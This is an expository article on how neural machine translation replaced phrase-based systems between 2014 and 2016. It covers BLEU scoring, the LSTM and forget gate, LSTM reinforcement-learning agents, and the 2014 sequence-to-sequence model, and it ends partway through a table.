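# Neural machine translation, 2014–2016: how recurrent networks replaced phrase-based systems, and what reinforcement learning contributed

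## How machines translated before 2014, and how translations are scored

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Between 2014 and 2016, the field replaced its main method. Older systems pieced together translations of short word sequences, using counts from previously translated text. Newer systems use a single neural network trained end to end on sentences paired with their translations, and Google moved its public service to this method in 2016. The 2014 neural systems learned from examples of correct translations, which is called supervised learning. Some used a kind of network called long short-term memory (LSTM), and others used a related design, the gated recurrent unit. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, was a separate line of research that was first applied to neural translation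 in 2015.

### From written rules to counted phrases

For about four decades, translation programs ran on rules. According to Zhang and Zong (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation*, bilingual linguists wrote rules for analysing the source sentence, converting it into the other language and generating the output. This took a lot of work, and the programs failed on constructions that nobody had foreseen. Hutchins (2008), in *Outline of the Evolution of Machine Translation*, dates the first demonstration to January 1954 and the great disappointment to 1966, when the American ALPAC report concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Some rule-based systems did go into service, including Systran, which the European Commission acquired in 1976. Hutchins (2014) places the turning point around 1990, when IBM published its experiments with Candide,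 a system that used large collections of text instead of syntactic or semantic rules.

The reasoning behind it fits in a line of algebra. Let f be the foreign sentence and e a candidate English one. The best translation is the e with the highest probability given f, and by Bayes' rule that is the e that maximises

Pr(e) × Pr(f | e).

The first factor, the language model, measures how plausible e is as English, and the second, the translation model, measures how well e accounts for f. Brown and colleagues named these two parts in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), along with a third, a method of searching for the sentence that makes the product largest. The translation model needs parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), while the language model needs only text in the target language, which is far easier to find. IBM's models worked word by word. In the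 early 2000s researchers moved to translating short sequences of words, an approach called phrase-based translation.

### One sentence through a phrase-based system

*Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) gave the method its standard form. The German sentence "er geht ja nicht nach hause", from the tutorial *Open Source Statistical Machine Translation* (Koehn and Hoang, 2012), is short enough to follow through the whole process. Its literal translation is "he goes yes not after house", and it means "he does not go home".

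Before the system can translate a sentence, its builders collect parallel text, and an alignment program guesses which words in each pair of sentences translate each other. Nobody marks the links by hand. Instead, the program passes through the data many times, raising the probability of word pairs that often occur together. IBM's alignment models can link a foreign word to at most one English word, so Koehn and colleagues ran the program in both directions, kept the links on which the two runs agreed, and added neighbouring links from either run.

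From the aligned text, the system extracts and counts every pair of word sequences whose words link only to each other. Suppose "nach hause" appears 1,000 times and is paired with "home" in 600 of them. The probability of "home" given "nach hause" is 0.6, and systems usually store the probability in the reverse direction too. These pairs form the phrase table. "Phrase" here means any run of words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit. For example, German "es gibt" literally translates as "it gives" and means "there is", and neither expression is a unit in a syntax tree. When Koehn and colleagues admitted only syntactic units, the table shrank by over 80% and the translations got worse. Sequences of three words were long enough for top performance.

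For the sample sentence, the table lists "he" or "it" for "er"; "is", "goes" or "go" for "geht"; and "home" or "return home" for "nach hause", among many others. An n-gram language model helps choose among them. It estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it, again by counting. A trigram model uses two words of context, so the probability of "he does not go home" includes the probability of "go" after "does not" and of "home" after "not go".

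The English order differs from the German, so the system must also score reordering. Koehn and colleagues described a simple rule in which the system multiplies the score by α raised to the power |a − b − 1| each time it moves to a new source phrase. Here a is the position where the new phrase starts, b is the position where the previous one ended, and α is a number below one. The good translation takes "er" (word 1), then "ja nicht" (words 3 and 4), then goes back for "geht" (word 2), then jumps ahead to "nach hause" (words 5 and 6). The exponents are 0, 1, 3 and 2, so the total penalty is α⁶, while a translation in German order has no penalty.

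How much should each of these considerations count? Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, replaced IBM's product with a weighted sum, the log-linear score:

score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f).

Each h is a feature, such as the logarithm of the language-model probability or the number of output words, and each λ is the weight of its feature. IBM's formula is the special case with two features and both weights equal to one. The table below compares two candidates. The reordering row is calculated from the positions in the sentence; the other feature values are invented for illustration.

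| | he does not go home | he goes not home |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase table (log probability) | −4 | −4 |
| Language model (log probability) | −9 | −14 |
| Reordering (minus the exponents) | −6 | 0 |
| Score with all weights at 1 | −19 | −18 |
| Score with the reordering weight at 0.5 | −16 | −18 |

With equal weights, the bad translation scores higher, but halving one weight reverses the result without changing any of the models. On a German–English task about appointments and travel, Och and Ney raised the BLEU score (an automatic measure from 0 to 100, defined below) from 43.9 to 49.7 just by training the weights.

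The system still has to find the highest-scoring sentence, and the number of ways to pick and order phrases grows exponentially with the length of the input. Systems usually shorten the search with beam search, which keeps only the few highest-scoring partial translations at each step. The program that does this, called the decoder, starts with an empty translation and extends it by one phrase in every available way ("he", "it", "are"). It then extends the results, each time marking off the German words it has covered. The decoder compares partial translations only with others that cover the same number of German words. Their scores include an estimate for the remaining words, since otherwise a candidate that translated the easy words first would score misleadingly well. Koehn and colleagues found that a beam of 100 candidates was enough. Beam search can still miss the best translation under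 the model, because the beginning of that translation may score too low to be kept.

Tuning sets the weights, and the standard procedure came from Och (2003), *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*. *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses* (Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet, 2009) describes how it works. The system translates a small set of sentences, typically 500 to 1,000, and keeps a list of its best candidates for each. A search then adjusts the weights so that the top-ranked candidates score as well as possible, usually by BLEU. The system translates the set again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats until the weights stop changing. The tuning sentences must not come from the training text. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) explains that the phrase table contains long sequences from that text, and tuning on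 it would make the system rely on them far too much.

### Why the method dominated, and where it failed

By 2007 phrase-based translation was "the dominant paradigm in machine translation research", according to *Moses* (2007), which introduced an open-source toolkit of that name. One reason is that it scored better than what came before. In the 2003 experiments, French–English output rose from 27.9 BLEU with a word-based IBM model to 33.9, and Chinese–English from 11.9 to 14.2. It also improved steadily with more data, and researchers could add a new idea as one more feature without rebuilding the system. Free software also helped it spread. Koehn and Hoang listed the European Commission and the software company Autodesk among the users of Moses, and academic groups treated the toolkit as the baseline to beat.

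Those groups met at WMT, a yearly workshop (later a conference) with a public translation contest. The organisers supply training data and a common test set, and teams submit their systems' translations. Old test sets, such as newstest2009, remain in use as benchmarks, so researchers can measure progress from year to year. Koehn (2010), for instance, reported an average gain of 2.16 BLEU over his group's entry of the year before on the same test set, which was typical progress for a mature method. He attributed most of the gains to larger training corpora and basic modelling.

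The failures follow from the design. In another of Koehn and Hoang's sentences, "Sie will eine Tasse Kaffee trinken" ("she wants to drink a cup of coffee"), German puts "trinken" (drink) at the end, while English needs it straight after "wants to". Under the simple reordering rule, the jumps forward and back together carry a penalty of α⁷, and every word added to the description of the coffee makes both jumps longer. The language model cannot reliably compensate because it conditions on only a few preceding words.

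Agreement suffers for a similar reason. The English verb "work" corresponds to several French forms, depending on who is working, and the subject may be well outside the phrase that contains the verb. A phrase table stores "travaille" and "travaillent" as different strings. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, 2019) starts with such errors in number and gender, then turns to harder ones in tense. The basic phrase-based model does not consider syntax directly, as Neubig and Watanabe note, but researchers did add syntactic features and build models on syntax trees.

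A third weakness is that the alignment program, phrase table, language model and reordering model are trained separately, and only the final weights are tuned for translation quality. If the alignment program links the wrong words, the error passes into the phrase table, and tuning can only reduce the weight given to the table as a whole. Zhang and Zong blame this complicated combination of hand-designed components for statistical systems' failure to make full use of large parallel corpora.

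These weaknesses matter less between closely related languages with similar word order, where phrase-based systems stayed competitive for years. In *The TALP-UPC System for the WMT Similar Language Task* (Biesialska, Guardia and Costa-jussà, 2019), a phrase-based system scored 65.0 BLEU on Spanish–Portuguese, against 58.4 for a basic neural system. On Czech–Polish, a more distant pair by the paper's measure, the neural system scored 11.7 and the phrase-based system 9.9.

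### BLEU, the standard score

Almost every claim of progress in this period is based on BLEU, a score that compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references, and counts the word sequences they share. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) because, they wrote, human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes.

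For each length n from one to four, take all the n-word sequences (n-grams) in the output and compute the fraction that also occur in the reference. Call it pₙ. Each reference word can be used up only once. Without that restriction the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "the cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2 out of 7. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four fractions times a brevity penalty:

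BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) ).

BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. BLEU scores originally ran from 0 to 1, but most later papers multiply them by 100.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat sat on a mat". Five of the six words match, so p₁ = 5/6. Of the five word pairs, "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat on" match, so p₂ = 3/5. Two of the four triples match, and one of the three four-word sequences ("the cat sat on"), so p₃ = 2/4 and p₄ = 1/3. Both sentences have six words, so there is no length penalty. The product of the fractions is 1/12, its fourth root is 0.537, and the BLEU score is about 54. One wrong article lowers the score from 100 to 54 because every longer sequence that contains it also fails to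 match.

Suppose the output is "the cat was sitting on the rug", a good translation of the French "le chat était assis sur le tapis". It shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ is zero and the whole score is zero, even though the wrong translation "the cat sat on the hat" scores 76.

Papineni and colleagues knew about this, and gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references have "economy of East Asia". They intended BLEU for whole test sets, where n-gram counts from all sentences are combined. A zero fraction is then very rare, and bad luck with phrasing should affect all systems about equally. In their test, the scores of five translators of Chinese (three commercial programs and two people) correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. However, these correlations rest on only five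 points, two of them humans well ahead of the machines. They also don't establish that bad luck affects two quite different kinds of system equally, which human judges tested in the contests of 2015 and 2016.

BLEU scores are comparable only between systems tested on the same test set with the same references. A score of 100 is not a realistic ceiling, since one human translator in the same paper scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two.

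### Neural networks and two ways to train them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. These are different from the λ weights above, of which a phrase-based system has far fewer. The network's first layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve, and sends the new list to the next layer, which does the same. To process language, the network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that are also adjustable.

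Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A neural language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the network gave "sat" a probability of 0.1 after "the cat", the loss is 2.3; at 0.5 it would be 0.7. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. Words used in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns from "the cat sat" also affects its predictions for "the dog sat". This is an advantage over an n-gram table, which counts the two phrases separately.

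Unlike a plain feedforward network, which accepts a fixed number of words, a recurrent network can take a sequence of any length. It reads one word at a time and carries forward a vector called the hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new word. In principle the state can preserve information from the first word to the last, but simple recurrent networks are hard to train to do this over long stretches. The LSTM was invented in 1997 to address this problem.

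In supervised learning, the error signal comes from examples of the right answer. A translation network receives "er geht ja nicht nach hause" together with "he does not go home", and training raises the probability of "he", then of "does" given "he", then of "not" given "he does", and so on. This is called maximum-likelihood training. Each word gets its own correction, and the words before it always come from the correct translation.

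In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own translation, perhaps "he goes not home", and receives a number called the reward, which might be the BLEU score. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more probable and those that led to low rewards less probable. The reward does not identify "goes" as the mistake, so the network has to learn this over many attempts, which makes learning slower and noisier. But the reward can be anything measurable, including the score researchers will use to judge the system. Minimum error rate training could already optimize for that score, but it adjusted only the feature weights, not the underlying models.

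### Neural networks inside the old systems

Neural networks were used as components of translation systems well before 2014, as *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes. In 2006, Holger Schwenk and colleagues used a feedforward language model to re-rank candidate translations from a statistical system. Unlike n-gram counts, the network could generalise between similar words, but it had no access to the source sentence. In 2012, Schwenk used a feedforward network to score how well the two phrases in each phrase pair translated each other.

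Jacob Devlin and colleagues (2014), like Le and colleagues (2012), widened the input instead. Their network predicted the next target word from the preceding target words and a window of source words. In the German example, a model choosing the word after "he does not" could use "geht" and its neighbours, whereas an ordinary language model could use only the preceding English words. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013) used recurrent networks in the same role.

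Stahlberg observes that all these systems kept the log-linear combination. The network's output was another feature with its own weight. In a phrase-based system, the decoder could still build sentences only from pairs in the phrase table, so however well a network scored the candidates, it could not add phrase translations that were missing from the table.

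## The LSTM and its first use in reinforcement-learning agents, 1997–2010

Suppose a recurrent network reads a fifty-word sentence and gets the end wrong because of something at the beginning. To correct the error, training has to work out how a small change at word 1 would have altered the result at word 50. It does this by passing an error signal backwards one step at a time, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the signal is left after 50 steps. At 0.99, about 60% is left, and at 1.1 the signal grows about 117-fold. Researchers call the first problem the vanishing gradient and the last the exploding gradient, and the LSTM was a response to both.

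### Why the error signal fades

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explained where the factor comes from, drawing on an analysis in Sepp Hochreiter's diploma thesis of 1991. Take a network with one hidden unit, whose state at step t is

hₜ = σ(w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ).

Here xₜ is the input, w and u are weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each step back in time multiplies the error by w times the slope of σ, and that slope is never more than 0.25. If w is 2, each step multiplies the error by at most 0.5, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of it remains.

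Larger weights, a higher learning rate or extra units do not solve the problem. A much larger weight pushes the unit onto the flat part of its activation curve, where the slope falls towards zero faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate enlarges the corrections from recent and distant words equally, so the recent ones still dominate. Extra units give the error more paths, but contributions from different paths can have opposite signs and cancel. The network still learns, but only from inputs within the last few steps.

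### The memory cell

For the factor to be exactly 1 at every step, the weight times the slope must always equal 1, so the curve must be a straight line. The simplest such unit copies its own value forward with a weight of 1. If nothing disturbs it, it keeps its value indefinitely and passes errors back unchanged. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber named this the "constant error carrousel".

The unit is not much use on its own, because training pulls its incoming weight in two directions. The same weight has to let one important word in and keep the next forty out. Similarly, the outgoing weight must release the stored value at the right moment and block it at all others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates. A gate is a small trainable unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies whatever passes through it. That output depends on the current input, so the gate can be open for one word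 and closed for the next.

The table gives the LSTM in the form that later became standard. [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] is the current input joined to the network's previous output, and A, B, C and D are four sets of weights. The formulas leave out the constant that each unit adds.

| Part | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(A[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | how much new content enters the cell |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(B[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | how much old content stays |
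| Output gate | oₜ = σ(C[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(D[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | the new content, between −1 and 1 |
| Cell | cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ | the stored value |
| Output | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) | the part of the stored value that other units receive |

In "the dogs that chased the postman yesterday were hungry", the verb is "were" rather than "was" because of "dogs", six words earlier. With invented values, an LSTM cell reading "dogs" might take in a candidate value of 1 through an input gate at 0.9, storing 0.9. For the next five words, the input gate stays shut and the forget gate stays at 0.99, which leaves 0.86. After "yesterday", the output gate opens fully and the network receives the tanh of the stored value, about 0.69, which signals that the subject is plural. Trained networks are rarely this easy to interpret, and may spread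 such a fact over many cells.

The line for the cell is the important one. A simple recurrent network passes its entire old state through weights and a squashing curve at every step. The LSTM adds new content to the old value, so an error that reaches cₜ goes on to cₜ₋₁ multiplied only by fₜ. The 1997 cell had no forget gate. Its update was

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ,

which makes the factor exactly 1. Errors can also travel back through the gates, since these depend on the previous output, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut those routes off during training. They used such errors to adjust the gates' own weights and sent them no further back.

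### Holding one symbol for a thousand steps

Their second experiment tested this on sequences designed to be too hard for ordinary networks. The easiest version had only two training sequences. Both had the same 99 symbols in the middle, but one began and ended with x and the other with y. The network had to predict each next symbol, and it could get the last one right only by retaining the first for 100 steps.

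Real-time recurrent learning and backpropagation through time were the standard training methods of the time. At its best setting, real-time recurrent learning solved a four-step version of the task in 78% of trials, but it never solved a ten-step version. At 100 steps, both methods failed in every trial, even after five million sequences. The LSTM succeeded in every trial, after 5,040 sequences on average. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's, which compressed the predictable parts of a sequence, succeeded in a third of trials. It failed when random symbols replaced the fixed middle, because there was nothing left to compress, while the LSTM needed 5,680 sequences.

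In the hardest version of the task, the relevant symbol came second, and at least 1,000 random symbols followed before a trigger marked the point where the network had to answer. The LSTM learned the task after 49,000 sequences when there were 1,000 different distracting symbols, but it needed 203,000 when there were only 50 and each appeared far more often. The network had two memory cells, although one would have been enough.

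These tasks are artificial, and such tests can be misleading. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had found that several long-delay problems in the literature were so easy that picking weights at random solved them faster than the published learning methods, and they designed most of their own tasks to rule this out. Still, the network in this experiment had to remember only one choice between two symbols, whereas a translator has to retain the content of a whole sentence. The 1997 results don't establish how much an LSTM can hold at once.

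### The forget gate

The 1997 LSTM cell can add to its value but cannot clear it. This did little harm in the original experiments, because the program reset every cell to zero at the end of each sequence. An unbroken stream has no endpoint at which to reset the cells. If a cell's inputs are mostly positive, its value drifts upwards until it reaches the flat part of the output curve, where the gradient vanishes after all. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew about the drift and reduced it by starting training with the input gates nearly shut.

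Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, turned standard test problems into continuous streams and found that every algorithm failed on them, including the LSTM. They added a forget gate, and the LSTM then solved the same problems easily. A later reimplementation, cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, shows why the original LSTM failed. It uses strings from an artificial grammar in which the second symbol, T or P, appears again just before the end. The 1997 cell learns the grammar's local rules, but when the T or P is due, it assigns probability to both because remnants of earlier strings have corrupted the cell. The version with a forget gate learns to clear the cell at the end of each string.

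The forget gate brings back the multiplier that the 1997 design had removed. A multiplier of 0.99 preserves 60% of an error over 50 steps, while 0.9 preserves almost none of it. But the network sets the multiplier at each step and can learn to keep it near 1 for as long as information must be kept. Gradients could also still explode, so the LSTM translation system of 2014 shrank any gradient that exceeded a fixed size.

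### Agents that need a memory

All these experiments used supervised learning. Researchers in reinforcement learning wanted networks with memory for their own reason. Many of their methods assumed that an agent could see everything relevant to its next action, but often it can't. Two junctions in a building may look identical, for example, and the agent can tell them apart only by remembering something it saw earlier. A fixed window of recent observations helps only if it includes that earlier observation.

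Bram Bakker built a test for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the T-junction at the far end. In the corridor it sees the same thing at every step. At the junction, a correct turn earns a reward of 4 and a wrong one a reward of −0.1, and either turn ends the episode. Standing still also earns −0.1. Bakker varied the length of the corridor from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten agents at each length.

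The network had three memory cells and twelve ordinary hidden units. For each of the four possible moves it produced an estimate of how much reward would follow. Long corridors make such estimates hard to use. Bakker discounted future reward by 2% per step, so a reward of 4 is worth about 1.46 from 50 steps away and 1.43 from 51, and small errors in the network can easily hide a difference of that size. He therefore used a method called Advantage learning, which trains the estimate A for taking action a in situation s towards

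V(s) + (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) / κ.

V(s) is the highest estimate among the available actions, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor (0.98) and κ is a constant (0.1). Once learning is complete, the bracket is zero for the best action, so that action's estimate equals V(s). For an action that loses 0.1 of expected reward, the bracket is −0.1, and dividing by κ puts its estimate 1 below V(s). The method therefore makes every gap between good and bad actions ten times as wide.

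Bakker also added eligibility traces and directed exploration. Eligibility traces spread each correction over the weights that had contributed to recent actions as well as the latest one. In directed exploration, a second, feedforward network used the current observation to predict where the value estimates were likely to be wrong, and the agent acted more randomly there. This was crucial in the maze because an untrained agent wanders, so it takes far more than 50 steps to reach the end of a 50-step corridor, and its history is different every time. It has to learn to walk straight to the junction before it can find out that the sign matters. With directed exploration, the agents learned to act predictably in the corridor and to experiment at the junction.

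Bakker compared the LSTM with a simple recurrent network and with a table of values plus one memory bit that the agent could switch on and off. He kept everything else the same apart from settings such as the learning rate. All ten LSTM agents succeeded at every corridor length up to 50, and the success rate fell gradually in longer corridors. Both alternatives failed at much shorter lengths, and where they succeeded they took longer to learn. When Bakker replaced two of the three numbers that the agent saw in the corridor with random values, the LSTM still performed much better than the alternatives.

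In a harder task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. In half the episodes the left and right controls were swapped, and the agent could see which setting applied, but only during the first second (50 time steps). Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both settings, after an average of 6.25 million practice steps. The other eight kept it balanced for hundreds or thousands of steps. The simple recurrent network never kept it balanced beyond the first 50 steps.

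The limit of 50 is probably not very firm. Nielsen (2006) repeated the maze experiments in a Copenhagen master's thesis, *Solving POMDP with Reinforcement Learning and Extended Long Short-Term Memory*, and reported that corridors could go well beyond 70. Nielsen also confirmed that directed exploration worked better than undirected exploration, but found that eligibility traces had no effect or made learning worse. The replication was not fully independent, since Nielsen found errors in his program by comparing it with Bakker's code, and even then the two programs never agreed completely.

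### Recurrent policy gradients

Bakker's agents learned to estimate the value of each action and usually chose the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are used only to choose actions, and they can be more complicated than the behaviour they support. In the T-maze, the agent needs to go straight and then follow the sign, but the values change at every step of the corridor.

Wierstra, Foerster and colleagues (2007), in *Solving Deep Memory POMDPs with Recurrent Policy Gradients*, trained the agent's behaviour directly on POMDPs, decision problems in which the agent sees only part of its situation. Their LSTM gave each action a probability, and the agent chose at random according to those probabilities. Training then made the agent's actions more probable if the rewards that followed were above a running average, and less probable if they were below it. This is a form of the REINFORCE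 rule, which translation researchers took up in 2015. The new step was to pass the correction back from the output units through the LSTM's memory, as supervised training does with an error.

Wierstra and colleagues tested a network of ten memory cells on corridors of 10 to 100 steps, with ten runs at each length. It solved the maze up to length 90, and on corridors longer than 40 steps it needed less than a tenth as many iterations as Bakker's method. However, they took Bakker's results from his paper instead of rerunning his system, which had three memory cells. Nielsen had already extended Bakker's method past 70 steps, so the gap between 50 and 90 steps partly reflects how well each group had tuned its system.

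They also had the agent balance two poles of different lengths on one cart without seeing any of the speeds, so it had to infer them from successive positions. The agent needed 5,649 attempts on average to go 10,000 steps without a fall, compared with 4,981 when it could see the speeds. By their account, no other method that trained a single agent had solved this version.

Wierstra, Förster and colleagues added a much less orderly maze in *Recurrent Policy Gradients* (2009; journal publication 2010). The agent starts at a random place, its moves often go wrong, and each of its four wall sensors gives a false reading 10% of the time. Because some starting points are much closer to the goal than others, a fixed average reward is a poor standard of comparison. Wierstra and colleagues therefore trained a second LSTM to predict future reward from the agent's history, using supervised learning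 on the rewards that followed. The agent reached the goal in 95% of trials, with a median of 58 steps, slightly better than the 93.9% and 61 steps of Bakker's method. Humans always reached the goal and took 29 steps.

Their last test was a car-racing simulator. The network steered while the program raised the speed from 10 to 70 km/h over half an hour. In all ten runs, the car stayed on the road after about two minutes of practice, but its driving became unstable above 70 km/h. The best lap took just under three minutes, twice as long as a trained human needed.

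### How the LSTM reached translation

These agents had only a few memory cells and learned to remember one or two facts. Large laboratories came to use the LSTM through a different line of work, speech and handwriting recognition, in which researchers trained it on labelled examples. In 2006 Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and two co-authors published connectionist temporal classification, a way to train a recurrent network on a recording and its transcript without marking where each sound begins. The method assumes that the output comes in the same order as the input. That holds for speech, but not for translation, where the "nicht" of "er geht ja nicht nach hause" has to move ahead of the verb.

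In 2013 Graves, Navdeep Jaitly and Abdel-rahman Mohamed applied multilayer LSTMs to speech recognition, and Graves also used LSTMs to generate handwriting. Graves was then at the University of Toronto, where Ilya Sutskever earned his doctorate before joining Google. In 2014 Sutskever and two Google colleagues built a translation system from LSTMs.

That paper, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, took its LSTM equations from Graves's handwriting work. The other early translation network of 2014, by Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used a simpler unit "motivated by the LSTM". This became known as the gated recurrent unit. It has two gates and no separate memory cell, and its state is

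hₜ = zₜ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) × h̃ₜ,

where h̃ₜ is the new content and zₜ is a gate. As in the LSTM, the old value enters by addition, and when zₜ is near 1 it passes through almost unchanged. In preliminary experiments Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results from an ordinary unit without gates.

The table sets the reference lists and methods of both papers against the history told so far.

| Earlier work | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le | Cho and colleagues |
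|---|---|---|
| Vanishing-gradient analyses of 1991 and 1994 | cited | not cited |
| LSTM of 1997 | cited and used | cited as the model for a simpler unit |
| Forget gate of 2000 | used through Graves's equations, not cited | not cited; the unit's own gates do a similar job |
| Graves's work on sequences | cited and used | cited |
| LSTM agents of Bakker and of Wierstra and colleagues | neither cited nor used | neither cited nor used |

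Reference lists are imperfect evidence of influence, since people read more than they cite, but here the methods are consistent with the lists. Both 2014 networks used maximum-likelihood training, with no reward, exploration or value estimates. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le even explained one of their tricks, feeding in the source sentence backwards, in terms of "minimal time lag", a term from the supervised LSTM papers for the delay between an input and the output that depends on it.

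Bakker described the LSTM as a supervised-learning design that he was borrowing. Researchers therefore took it from supervised learning both times, for agents in 2001 and for translation in 2014. The reinforcement-learning work did show early on that the same cell could learn from a quite different training signal, though each network had to learn its own task from scratch.

### Who gets the credit

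Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that the field gives his group too little credit. His main claim about the LSTM concerns the vanishing gradient, which he likes to call the "fundamental deep learning problem". He told Serious Science that Hochreiter, his first student, identified and analysed it in the 1991 thesis. The better-known account is a 1994 journal article by Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called a "very similar, more recent analysis" in the LSTM paper.

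Schmidhuber is right about the dates. The thesis came three years before Bengio's article, though it was a student's diploma thesis in German, and researchers elsewhere were far more likely to come across an English journal article. Those directly involved do not seem to have disputed the point. Hochreiter, Bengio, Frasconi and Schmidhuber wrote a joint paper on the problem in 2001, and Bengio has since cited the thesis alongside his own article. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le also cite both.

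The forget gate is a stronger example of neglected work. Most people who describe the LSTM give the version with three gates but cite the 1997 paper, which has two. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the third, the forget gate, and the best-known translation paper of 2014 used it without mentioning them.

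## The LSTM encoder–decoder of 2014

A translation often has a different number of words from the original, so a network cannot output one word for each word it reads. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google handled this with two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second, the decoder, generates the translation from that list, one word at a time. The system has no phrase table, alignment program or separate language model.

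### One sentence through the network

Let x₁ to xₘ be the source words, y₁ to yₙ the output words, and v the list of numbers that the encoder produces. The network gives a translation the probability

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₘ) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one word given the source sentence and all the output words before it, whereas an n-gram model uses only the previous few words. The last y is always an end-of-sentence symbol, so the probabilities also determine how long the translation is. IBM's approach used separate translation and language models, but here a single model replaces both.

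To translate "she is tired" into the French "elle est fatiguée", the encoder starts with the vector for "she", a list of 1,000 numbers. It passes this vector through four LSTM layers, each of which updates its memory cells and sends its output to the next. The encoder does the same for "is", "tired" and an end-of-sentence symbol, without producing any words. It then passes the final state of its cells to the decoder as the vector v. With four layers, 1,000 cells in each and two numbers per cell (the stored value and the output), v has 8,000 numbers.

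The decoder starts with these 8,000 numbers as its state. Its top layer gives a score to each of 80,000 French words, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose "elle" gets 0.7. The decoder then takes "elle" as its next input and gives "est" 0.9. The choice between "fatiguée" and the masculine "fatigué" for the third word depends on "elle", two words back. The decoder's cells can carry that information forward, so suppose "fatiguée" gets 0.6. The end-of-sentence symbol gets 0.95, and the product of these four invented probabilities is 0.36.

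In training, the loss for this sentence is minus the logarithm of 0.36, or 1.02. The gradient runs back through the decoder, through v and into the encoder, so both networks learn from the same errors. The encoder learns to store in v whatever helps the decoder, without anyone specifying what v should contain. When Sutskever, Vinyals and Le plotted the vectors of a few phrases in two dimensions, phrases with the same words in a different order were apart, while active and passive versions of the same statement were close together. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that so few examples could be cherry-picked.

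The system translates a new sentence with a beam search much simpler than the phrase-based one. It extends each partial translation with every word in the vocabulary, and it does not need to track which source words it has translated, because the vector v represents the whole source sentence at every step.

### Size and training

The network had 384 million weights, most of them for the vocabulary. Each of the 160,000 English and 80,000 French words had a vector of 1,000 numbers, which took 240 million weights in total, and computing the output scores took another 80 million. The two LSTMs had 32 million each.

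Each additional layer lowered the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word, by nearly 10%. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely words. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le suspected that the improvement came from the larger hidden state, since each layer added 2,000 numbers to v.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained their LSTM network on 12 million sentence pairs from the WMT'14 English–French data, with 304 million English words and 348 million French ones. One graphics processor (GPU) handled about 1,700 words per second. At that speed, training would have taken more than a month, so they split the network across eight GPUs. Four held one layer each, and the other four shared the scoring of the 80,000 words in the output vocabulary. The speed rose to 6,300 words per second, and seven and a half passes through the data took about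 ten days.

### Reading the source backwards

The model worked best when the encoder read each source sentence in reverse. For example, the encoder read "tired is she" and the decoder still produced "elle est fatiguée". Reversing the source raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 and lowered perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7, with no change to the network.

The table shows how many steps separate each English word from its French counterpart when one sentence follows the other, ignoring the end-of-sentence symbol.

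| Source order | she – elle | is – est | tired – fatiguée | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
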